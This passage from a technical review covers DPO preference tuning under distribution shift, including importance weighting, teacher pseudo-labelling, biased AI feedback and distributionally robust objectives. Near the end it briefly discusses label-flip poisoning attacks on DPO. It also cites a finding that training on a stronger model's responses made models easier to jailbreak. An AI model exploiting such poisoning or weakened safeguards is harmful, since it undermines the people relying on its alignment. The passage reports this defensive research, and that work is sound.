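A weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in the margin. In the short-and-long example, the weights of 3 and 0.33 differ by a factor of 9, so two such pairs influence training equally when their margins differ by log 9, or about 2.2. That difference is large relative to a margin of 1 but small relative to a margin of 50.

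Wang and colleagues replace the tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. The same two pairs then contribute equally to the gradient when one margin is three times the other, however large both become. In tests on classifying cats and dogs, and hair colour in celebrity photographs, training with a weighted version of this loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. It worked best with exaggerated weights, such as the square of the true ratio for hair colour, so the weighted loss no longer estimates the deployment loss. In DPO, the link between the margin and the probability that a user prefers a response depends on the logistic loss, so using this loss instead would also break that link.

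### Whether the weights fade in DPO

DPO's logistic loss does not stop the margin from growing when all the labels on a pair agree. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios, which can come from making each token of a 200-token rejected reply about 22% less likely. The loss on the pair is then 0.007, so tripling the pair's weight changes little.

In the short-and-long example, users who see the same pair disagree, so the best margin is finite and always depends on the weights. But a real dataset may contain each prompt only once, with a single label. A large enough policy could then fit every label separately, including the minority opinions, as Byrd and Lipton's network fitted the flipped labels.

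The main reason for doubt is the length of training. Byrd and Lipton also tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. DPO runs are short too. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization tests, several methods peaked before using half of the data. A developer who stops that early probably stops well before the effect of the weights fades, but the amount of correction then depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose that point.

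Fading is also less likely when the irrelevant pairs have weights close to zero. The shift of log w has no lower limit as w approaches zero, and a weight of zero deletes the pair. Byrd and Lipton found that deletion has a lasting effect. This may explain why weighting still helped in Fang and colleagues' experiments after many passes through images with wrong labels. For IW-DPO, it suggests that a correction that mostly discards harmful answers or science fiction would last, while one that gives cultural preferences weights of 1.6 and 0.4 would fade more easily over a long training run.

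Dynamic weighting has another problem if training runs long enough for the policy to memorize its training pairs. Losses on these pairs fall towards zero, while losses on the deployment sample, which the policy never trains on, stay higher. Matching the two sets of losses then gives more weight to the training pairs the policy has not yet memorized, whether or not they resemble deployment.

Weights can matter a great deal for language models under ordinary conditions. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human comparisons from the Arena site, targeting a set of 6,796 preference pairs about mathematics, science and coding. They used the same logistic loss on reward differences as DPO, and stopped training early based on 100 separate examples. Weighting cut the loss on unseen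 pairs from the target subjects by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss must therefore have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score.

Driss and colleagues calculate how the loss on the target set, after a stretch of training, would change if each training example counted slightly more, and then adjust the weights to reduce that loss. The resulting weights are not density ratios. The method did significantly worse when it looked only one or a few steps ahead. The result shows that weights can still matter with a logistic loss and a large pretrained model when training stops early. Driss and colleagues did not test estimated importance weights or longer training. A direct test for DPO would be to train policies with different weights for increasing numbers of passes and measure when their answers stop differing.

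## Creating data for the new domain instead of reweighting: a 2026 comparison

Reweighting cannot supply pairs that the training set lacks. A developer who has prompts from the new domain can instead ask a stronger model to answer them and train on the results, a technique called pseudo-labelling. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares pseudo-labelling with other ways of adapting a model to a new domain.

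### The tasks and training methods

Each task has a source domain with human preferences and a target domain without them. In the first task, models learn to summarize from 92,000 preference pairs about informal Reddit posts, then have to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. The second task moves from AskEngineers to AskCulinary, two Reddit forums in the SHP dataset. A later version of the paper adds a safety task, from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

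The researchers describe the shift as a difference in style, topic or implicit preference criteria, and do not separate these. Moving from Reddit to news changes both the prompts and the responses, since news summaries are formal. Preferences may change too, but the domains share no pairs that could be used to check this, as in IW-DPO's science experiment.

The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Most configurations began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, followed by one of five preference objectives:

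- DPO.
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty on the rejected one, and needs no reference policy.
- PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF.
- GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

The first three methods are offline because they learn from a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them.

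GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer against a reference, either the human-written summary or the forum answer that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tuned model won, and the generalization gap is its source win rate minus target win rate.

### How the pseudo-labels arise

The teacher is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the two students. For each target prompt, the procedure is:

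1. Ask the teacher for three answers that are accurate, comprehensive, well structured and appropriately concise.
2. Pair each non-empty answer with the answer already in the dataset.
3. Mark the teacher's answer as chosen and the existing one as rejected.
4. Fine-tune the student on the chosen answers, then apply a preference objective to the pairs. PPO and GRPO first need a reward model fitted to these pairs.

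The pairs in step 3 are labeled by who wrote each answer, as with the Olmo 3 pairs, and no judge compares the two answers. The researchers checked 200 pairs with GPT-5-nano, which preferred the teacher's answer in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs.

*More is Less* (2025) found a risk in pairs of this kind. When safety training used a stronger model's responses as the chosen ones, models became significantly easier to jailbreak, although their general performance hardly changed. The training loss fell quickly, which suggests that the models learned superficial differences between the two sources of responses.

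### Strategy and objective

The table gives Llama's win rates on news articles, in percent. The untuned model scored 16.0. The offline methods have two figures in the first row because the researchers ran them with and without an initial imitation stage.

| Training data | Imitation only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 36.1 | 38.3, 58.1 | 41.0, 51.1 | 35.3, 47.6 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
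| Imitation on both domains, Reddit preferences | 57.3 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Imitation on news, Reddit preferences | 54.9 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 63.1 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 83.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 61.4 | 80.2 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the objective. The last row supports this conclusion, since five of its six figures are within 5 points of each other and far above the rest of the table. The exception is PPO, whose news win rate rose by less than 2 points with pseudo-labelling. (PPO's Reddit win rate in that configuration is unclear, because the paper's table gives 71.87% and its text gives 31.87%.) The OLMo results show the same pattern. With pseudo-labelling, every method except PPO had a news win rate of 69% to 72%, while PPO reached 61%.

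Without adaptation, the offline methods did much better on Reddit than on news. The two DPO variants won 89.9% and 85.2% of Reddit comparisons, which was 31.8 and 46.9 points higher than their win rates on news. But the untuned model already had a gap of 29.0 points. The better DPO variant gained 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of its improvement carried over, and its news win rate was about the same as those of PPO and GRPO. The other variant transferred poorly, gaining 40 points on Reddit but only 22 on news. With OLMo, DPO on Reddit data alone had almost no gap, but it also had little effect, with win rates in both domains staying within 3 points of the untuned model's.

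A small gap can therefore mean that a model does equally badly in both domains. The gap also depends on the reference summaries, since a journalist's may be harder to beat than a Reddit user's.

The success of pseudo-labelling is harder to interpret than it looks from the table. Each training pair teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answer to the dataset's, and the test measures how often the student's answers beat the dataset's. The judge that scored the test had also approved a sample of the training pairs. Training the student to imitate the teacher scored as well as any preference objective, so the preference pairs added nothing to the win rate.

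Much of the benefit also had little to do with news. Llama won 59.6% of Reddit comparisons after imitating Reddit summaries, but 95.7% after imitating the teacher's summaries of news articles. The shift to the cooking forum caused hardly any loss, yet pseudo-labelling raised Llama's win rate there to as much as 76%, against 66% for the best other configuration. A control with the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts would show how much of the gain on news came from the new domain's prompts and how much from the teacher's better writing.

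The amount of teacher data mattered little. With only 10% of the 287,000 articles, imitation's score on news rose from 83.4% to 83.7%, and DPO's fell from 78.5% to 77.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that relevance to the domain matters more than quantity, but it could also mean that the student quickly learns a fixed way of writing.

### The cost in diversity

The researchers measured diversity by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each summary's meaning. The table shows semantic diversity for Llama on news articles.

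| Training data | Imitation only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Imitation on both domains, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A measure of varied wording also fell, from 0.86 for imitation of Reddit summaries to 0.51 for imitation of the teacher. The pseudo-labelled DPO model even used the same template for articles on food trends, Greek island tourism and football rules, first stating what the article discusses and then what the author argues or advises. Some of this loss of variety is harmless for summarization, because summaries of the same article should agree on the facts, and the pseudo-labelled models contradicted themselves less.

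Imitation alone reduced diversity to 0.07, so the main cause must be the teacher's text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which students inherit and amplify a teacher's lack of diversity. Depending on the dataset, imitation can move diversity up or down towards that of the training examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

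DPO itself narrows the range of outputs, as the first row of the table shows. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that DPO reduced the diversity of OLMo models much more than imitation did. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes such losses to the penalty for distance from the reference policy, and proves that the tuned model can produce the majority's preferred answer far more often than the majority's share. This follows from the DPO margin. If 60% of users prefer a short answer, the best margin is 0.41. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios is then 4.1, which multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy gave short answers half the time, the tuned model would give them 98% of the time.

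Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling when reliability matters most, and mixed imitation or online methods when variety is the priority. Judging by their figures, GRPO on pseudo-labelled data may be a compromise. It scored 80.2% on news, 3 points below imitation of the teacher, with more than three times the semantic diversity. They attribute the difference to exploration, since online methods train on answers the policy generates.

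Low diversity also makes the next shift harder to correct. If users' preferences change again, the developer will want to know which kinds of answer they now like, but a model that writes only one kind gives users little to choose between.

### What each approach requires

Pseudo-labelling needs a capable teacher and unlabelled prompts from the target domain. In this study it also needed existing answers to those prompts, which served as the rejected answers. News articles come with summaries and forum questions with replies, but a new service might have to use its current model's answers instead. IW-DPO needs no teacher, but people in the new setting have to label a small sample from deployment.

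Reweighting cannot make up for subjects missing from the old data, but a teacher can answer questions on them. If only preferences change, however, unlabelled prompts contain no evidence of the change. A labelled sample from deployment does, and IW-DPO can use it if its summary of each pair captures the label.

Karouzos and colleagues included no reweighting baseline, so their results don't show which approach works better. IW-DPO's improvement over standard DPO can't be compared with the gains here, because the tasks, references and training data all differ. Adding IW-DPO to the summarization task would have been unfair, since the Reddit data contain no news articles to upweight. A better comparison would start from a training set that mixes both domains, and give one method human labels and the other a teacher at the same total cost.

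### The teacher's errors as a new shift

Pseudo-labelling removes the prompt shift because the new prompts come from the target domain. It also changes the other two factors, the responses and the preference labels. The responses come from the teacher and the old dataset, and the labels always favour the teacher. Where users would have chosen differently, this creates a new preference-label shift. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* raises the same concern about training sets that mix human and synthetic data.

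A developer can also ask a model to compare two answers and record its choice. The effect of its mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose again that 60% of users prefer the short answer. If the labelling model reproduces users' choices but flips 20% of them at random, the short answer wins 56% of comparisons and the best margin shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, which still favours the short answer. If the model is biased towards long answers and picks the short one only 30% of the time, the margin becomes −0.85, which favours the long answer. Labelling more pairs with the same model would estimate this wrong margin more precisely but would not correct it.

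Both kinds of error occur. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement between AI and human labels rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the researchers moved the human-preferred answer from first to second place in the labelling prompt. Shuffling the answers turns this position bias into something closer to random noise, but it does not correct a bias toward longer answers or a certain style. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associate with engagement to those that engaged real users of online platforms, and found that the models may overweight explicit logical presentation.

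The cooking experiment may contain an example. Asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model tuned only on the engineering forum described dripping fat, smoke and flare-ups, while models adapted to cooking talked about stock and mirepoix. The automated judge tended to rate both kinds of answer as helpful. In a second judging prompt, the researchers also asked for a professional culinary manner and discouraged engineering jargon, which shows how much a label can depend on the instructions given to the labeller.

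Human checks on the judge, GPT-5-nano, were limited. For each forum, three volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers, and each agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs they did not call a tie. They agreed with each other on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. But the volunteers were not required to have any expertise in cooking, so they may not have shared the tastes of the forum's users.

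A small set of human labels can reveal a systematic error and partly correct it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose debiased DPO, which trains on many AI-labelled pairs and a few human-labelled ones. The AI evaluator also labels the human set, so that each of its n pairs has two labels. The method then minimizes

corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − (1/n) Σ w_i × [ loss with AI label − loss with human label ]

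The weight w_i adjusts for differences between the sources of the two sets of responses. It is the probability of both responses under the model that generated the responses in the AI-labelled set, divided by their probability under the source of the responses in the human-labelled set. It has no term for prompts, so the prompts in both sets must come from the same distribution.

The bracket is zero when the labels agree, and equals the margin or its negative when they disagree, depending on which answer the human chose. In the example with the biased model, the short answer wins 30% of AI comparisons and 60% of human ones. The correction therefore averages 0.3 × m, and subtracting it moves the best margin from −0.85 back to 0.41.

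The correction needs a large enough human-labelled set, and every disagreement between the human and AI labels adds noise. It can also be unstable when the policy is flexible. If a human-labelled pair resembles nothing in the AI-labelled set and its two labels disagree, the policy can lower the corrected loss without limit by pushing that pair's margin further towards the human's choice. Xia and colleagues report that, in tests on sentiment generation, summarization and dialogue, performance was close to that of a model trained entirely on human labels.

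*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) learns a reward from a small set of human-labelled pairs, finds a reward threshold that separates winning from losing responses, and uses it to assign pseudo-labels to unpaired responses. The preferences then come from people instead of a teacher, but a threshold learned in one domain may be wrong in another. If the labelled pairs come from the old domain, the pseudo-labels will reflect that domain's preferences instead of the new one's.

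## WDPO and KLDPO: training against the worst nearby distribution

A developer preparing a new service may have only old preference data, with no labelled pairs from deployment for IW-DPO to use and no new prompts for a teacher model to answer. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) handles this by preparing the model for many possible deployments at once. At NeurIPS 2025, Xu and colleagues presented two ways of applying DRO to DPO, called Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO).

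### The min-max objective

The developer first chooses an ambiguity set, the set of distributions to guard against. It contains every distribution P of whole preference pairs that lies within a distance ρ, the radius, of the training distribution:

ambiguity set = all P with D(P, p_train) ≤ ρ

Mathematicians call such a set a ball. Training then looks for the policy whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution in the ball:

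minimize over policies [ maximum over P in the ball of the expected DPO loss under P ]

With a radius of zero, this is ordinary DPO. Because P is a distribution over prompts, responses and labels together, the developer does not have to specify the type of shift. If the deployment distribution lies inside the ball, the deployment loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimized, but the developer cannot tell from the old data whether it does.

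### What each ball contains

The two methods measure distance differently, so their balls contain different changes. KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P, p_train) = Σ P(s) × log( P(s) / p_train(s) )

In the earlier example of short and long answers, three explanations fitted the same fall in the popularity of short answers. The new distribution's divergence from the training data is 0.83 if only the mix of prompts changed, 0.50 if only the preference changed and 0.51 if both did. A ball of radius 0.6 would therefore contain the last two, since it includes any distribution within that divergence, whichever part of the data changed.

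The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to a pair that is not in the training data. A KL ball therefore contains only reweightings of the recorded pairs. If the training data have no questions about tax, KLDPO cannot prepare the model for them, whatever the radius.

The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the version behind WDPO's algorithm, it is the square root of the average squared distance moved, under the plan that makes this average smallest. Probability can move to pairs that are not in the training data, so the ball might include a distribution containing a version of the panicking presenter's message in which the user has an exam the next day.

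WDPO requires a distance between preference pairs, including how much a changed label adds to it. If a changed label adds a distance of 1, a ball of radius 0.3 allows up to 0.3² = 9% of labels to flip. A larger distance allows fewer flips. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the distance may not match human judgments of similarity. For example, adding "not" to a request changes few words but can reverse which reply is better.

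### From the Wasserstein ball to a gradient penalty

No one can search through every distribution in a ball during training, so both methods use a shortcut. For WDPO, suppose the worst case moves the text of each pair by a small step. If the step goes in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the loss increases by roughly the length of its gradient times the length of the step. The average squared step cannot exceed ρ². The most damaging plan gives the longest steps to the pairs with the steepest losses, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it raises the average loss by

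ρ × √( (1/n) Σ ‖gradient of the loss on pair i with respect to its text‖² )

WDPO adds this amount to the ordinary DPO loss as a penalty. Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with a 2022 theorem by Gao and colleagues, which shows that the approximation error is of order 1/n when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the size of a real change among users does not depend on how much old data the developer has collected.

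By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair has length σ(−b · m) × ‖gradient of m‖. The penalty is therefore largest where the policy ranks a pair wrongly and a small change in wording would alter the margin a lot. For the presenter's two replies, the margin was 0.5 and the first factor was 0.38. If the gradient of the margin has length 2, the loss gradient has length 0.38 × 2 = 0.76.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the researchers cannot take a gradient with respect to the text itself. They take it with respect to the embeddings instead, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts each token. The label has no embedding, so the penalty covers changes in wording but not in the recorded preference. The ball in the theory can include reversed preferences, but the algorithm does not search for them directly.

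The researchers also simplify the penalty by dropping the square root. Each processor handles only a few pairs at a time, which makes an average over them noisy, so the researchers add ρ × ‖gradient‖² to each pair's loss separately. They argue that this is an upper bound because √x < x, but that inequality holds only when x is greater than 1. In the presenter example, the squared length is 0.57 and its square root is larger, at 0.76.

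### From the KL ball to exponential weights

For KLDPO the worst case has an exact form. Let l_i be the current loss on pair i and p_i the probability that the worst distribution gives it. The task is to maximize Σ p_i l_i while the probabilities add up to one and their divergence from equal weights stays within ρ. With a multiplier λ for the limit on the divergence and μ for the total, setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives

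l_i − λ [ log(n p_i) + 1 ] − μ = 0

Solving for p_i and rescaling,

p_i = exp(l_i / λ) / [ exp(l_1 / λ) + … + exp(l_n / λ) ]

The weights grow exponentially with the loss. In principle, λ must make the divergence equal ρ, but KLDPO fixes it in advance as a temperature, τ. For each temperature, the table shows the implied radius and the shares of the weight given to three pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5.

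| Temperature | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 1.5 | Implied radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 16% | 26% | 58% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 29% | 32% | 38% | 0.006 |

A lower temperature means a larger radius, but the radius also depends on how much the losses differ. At the start of DPO every pair has the same loss, so all weights are equal and the effective radius is zero. It then grows as the pairs' losses move apart during training.

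The experiments used temperatures from 0.005 to 0.1, which are less extreme for the Llama models than they look beside those in the table, because β was only 0.01 and this keeps the losses close together. If the log-ratios of two replies differ by 5, the margin is 0.05, and the loss on the pair is 0.668 or 0.718, depending on which reply is labeled as preferred. At a temperature of 0.05, the higher loss gets 2.7 times the weight of the lower. At 0.005, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few pairs can dominate a batch.

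IW-DPO also multiplies losses by weights, but it estimates the weights from a deployment sample. KLDPO's weights depend only on the policy's errors on the training data, so they do not indicate which pairs are common in deployment.

### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the parameters learned from a finite dataset approach those of the best robust policy for the chosen ball. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

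‖learned parameters − best robust parameters‖² ≤ √( 8K² log(2/δ) / (γ² c² n) )

K and γ depend on β and on the largest parameters allowed, and c measures how well the data cover different kinds of response pair. KLDPO has a similar bound with an extra constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. In both bounds, the distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), the same rate as for NS-DPO but slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for ordinary DPO. The researchers leave open whether a better proof could match ordinary DPO's rate.

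The theorem assumes a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant for the prompt. It also requires every distribution in the ball to cover all directions in which the features of two responses can differ. Xu and colleagues call this condition "moderately restrictive", and it becomes harder to satisfy as the ball grows.

The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, parameters of length at most 1 and a favorable c of 1, the bound at 95% confidence exceeds the greatest possible distance between two sets of parameters until n reaches about 270,000. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and the methods may do much better in practice. But the theorem applies to the exact min-max problem, which the two algorithms only approximate, and it does not guarantee that the deployment distribution will be inside the ball.

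### Experiments with changed preferences

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue short texts. A separately trained classifier scored each continuation for several emotions. The researchers labelled pairs of continuations using a mixture of two scores, with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, then evaluated the tuned models as the weight shifted towards anger. They tested two kinds of mixture, one that added the weighted scores and one that multiplied powers of the scores. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger rose, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable.

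The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as truthfulness and complexity separately. Two equally weighted qualities determined the training labels. The researchers scored the tuned models on five measures, most of which were not used directly to produce those labels. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of three pairs of qualities.

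Both experiments change only the preferences. The prompts come from the same source throughout, and one model writes all the training responses. The experiments therefore test preference-label shift, although the objective covers joint shifts.

A robust method should normally give up some performance when the distribution does not shift. In the emotion test, DPO did better near the training mixture, as the theory predicts. In the second experiment, the robust methods also did better on measures that helped determine the labels, so part of their advantage may come from something other than robustness to shift, such as less overfitting.

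The third experiment changes more at once, because both the prompts and the standard of success differ from training. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then ran the tuned models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks include tasks in following precise instructions, competition mathematics and multi-step reasoning about stories. These benchmarks check answers instead of measuring which of two a reader prefers. The table shows results on three of them, in percent. For KLDPO and WDPO, it uses the setting with the best instruction-following score.

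| Model | Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Story reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 8 | 35 |
| Llama 1B | WDPO | 52 | 9 | 34 |
| Llama 1B | KLDPO | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 3B | WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 3B | KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| Llama 8B | KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 36 |

KLDPO substantially improved instruction following at every model size. On the other three benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, science questions and broad knowledge, the methods scored within about 4 points of each other. The researchers did not run WDPO on the largest model because it computes a second gradient at each step.

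DPO's mathematics score fell to 3% on the largest model, below its score on the smallest, which suggests that DPO damaged an ability the model already had. On the hard algebra subtask, the 8B model scored 4% after DPO and 44% after KLDPO. The table has no scores for the untuned models, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the model's mathematics or only damaged it less. KLDPO also lost 8 points on story reasoning at this size. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

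### Choosing a radius without knowing the shift

The developer does not need to know the type of a future shift, but still has to guess its size to set the radius. Xu and colleagues call the radius "a design choice". The developer cannot choose it from the training data, because ordinary DPO should perform best in any comparison on held-out pairs from the same distribution.

Guessing too high is costly. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) objects that guarding against every change in the joint distribution forces training to deal with cases of no practical relevance, which can slow improvement on the data the model actually sees. The short-and-long example makes the cost visible. If the policy can set the margin for each type of prompt freely, KLDPO's best margin is

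m = [ τ / (τ + 1) ] × log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of training labels that favour the short answer. Ordinary DPO's best margin is the logarithm on its own. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO halves every margin, so type A's falls from 2.20 to 1.10. It never changes sign, so the policy becomes more cautious but does not switch to the other answer.

Once the radius reaches 0.41, the best robust policy is the untuned model. The ball then includes a distribution in which users split evenly on every type of prompt, and no policy can have an average loss below 0.693 there. The untuned model has zero margins, so its loss is exactly 0.693 under any distribution. Each of the three explanations lies further away than 0.41, so a ball wide enough to cover any of them would lead the developer not to tune the model at all.

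The next table gives the average loss of three policies on the training distribution and in the three possible deployments.

| Policy | No shift | Mix changed | Preference changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Untuned, or radius of 0.41 or more | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The results in the middle row partly address the objection. At this temperature the final radius is only 0.08, far too small to cover any of the three changes, yet KLDPO clearly improves on DPO in both cases where preferences changed. It does worse than DPO by 0.06 when there is no shift and by 0.03 when only the mix of prompts changes. A modest radius can therefore help even when the deployment distribution lies outside the ball, though the guarantee no longer applies.

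The experiments also suggest that the temperature does not have to be exact. On the smallest Llama model, KLDPO's scores at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 differed by no more than 3 points on any of the six benchmarks. A developer with dated preference data could fine-tune on the older pairs and choose the temperature that works best on the newer ones, assuming that the next shift will be about as large as the last. A developer could also choose the temperature using a small deployment sample. Choosing among three temperatures takes fewer labels than estimating a weight for every pair, but the method would then require deployment data, which it otherwise does not.

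Real policies share parameters across prompts, so the margins cannot move independently. Exponential weights can then not only shrink the margins but also favour the types of prompt that the policy handles worst, which helps if those types become more common in deployment. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) raises a different concern, that the approximations that make such methods practical may weaken their guarantees. Fixing the temperature instead of the radius is one such approximation, because the size of the ball then changes throughout training.

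### When a high loss comes from a wrong label

KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, whether the loss is high because the pair records an uncommon preference or because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Suppose every user prefers short answers to type A prompts, but 10% of the labels for those prompts favour long answers by mistake. At a temperature of 1, and at the margin that minimises the KLDPO loss, the mistaken labels get 25% of the weight among type A pairs.

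Researchers knew of this weakness before anyone applied DRO to DPO. *DORO* (2021) observes that worst-case training concentrates on high-loss data, where outliers are overrepresented. In its experiments, DRO was unstable on the original data, became stable after the researchers removed outliers, and deteriorated again when they added new ones. *Contextures* (2025) describes experiments of this kind on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and acknowledges that some of the removed examples were not really outliers.

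Dr. DPO weights pairs in the opposite direction. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed it for data with wrong labels. Its loss is

−β′ × log [ average of exp( −l_i / β′ ) ]

and training on it gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−l_i / β′). This is KLDPO's formula with a minus sign. For losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, the default β′ of 1 gives shares of 53%, 32% and 15%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same weight as the policy's current probability for the recorded choice, raised to the power 1/β′.

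The inner problem in Wu and colleagues' method maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, so it selects the nearby distribution with the lowest loss, although they describe the method as optimizing against the worst case. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites the general version of this result, which is that in DRO with a KL ball, a positive multiplier gives more weight to hard examples, while a negative one makes the model resistant to corrupted data.

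DPO already scales each update by a factor, and these weights combine with it. The table shows the resulting influence of a pair relative to one with a margin of zero, when τ and β′ are both 1.

| Policy's view of the pair | DPO | KLDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label, margin 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Undecided | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disagrees with the label, margin 3 | 1.9 | 20 | 0.18 |

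Under Dr. DPO, a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong has no more influence than one it ranks confidently right. If users disagree and 90% of labels favour the short answer, the KLDPO loss at temperature 1 is lowest when the policy's implied probability of preferring that answer is 75%. Dr. DPO at its default setting instead keeps pushing the policy towards the majority's choice, because no finite margin is optimal.

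That is sensible if the other 10% are errors, and Wu and colleagues tested it under those conditions. They randomly flipped some of the labels in about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on them. GPT-4 judged how often the model's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones.

| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
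|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| Preference accuracy | 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO led even when the researchers flipped no labels, which they attribute to errors already in the dataset. They may be right, since annotators make mistakes. But those errors don't obviously explain why Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points after the researchers corrupted 40% of its labels, so something besides the removal of noise probably affected the win rate.

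Random flipping is a preference-label shift, with noisy labels in training and clean ones in deployment. The true importance weight of a flipped pair is close to zero, and Dr. DPO moves the pair's weight towards that value. If the 10% are instead real users whose numbers are about to grow, their true importance weight is above one, and KLDPO correctly gives them more weight. The loss is the same in both cases, so whoever chooses between the methods has to make an assumption about where the high losses come from. Jian and Yang, who later tested WDPO and Dr. DPO under combined shifts, likewise class Dr. DPO as a method for preference noise, and WDPO and KLDPO as methods for shifts in the overall distribution.

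As a compromise, DORO discards a set share of the worst-fitting examples at each update and applies worst-case training to the rest, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains. The developer has to guess the share of outliers as well as the radius, and DORO could discard examples from a small group with unusual preferences along with the errors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from corrupted data.

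Training methods can also limit the damage from wrong labels without using the loss. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses up to K labels. For log-linear policies, reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the features of the two responses differ. Their method removes the K pairs with the largest differences before training, whether or not their labels were reversed. This requires no assumption about why a loss is high, but it discards good labels on some of the most informative pairs and requires an upper limit on the number of reversed labels.

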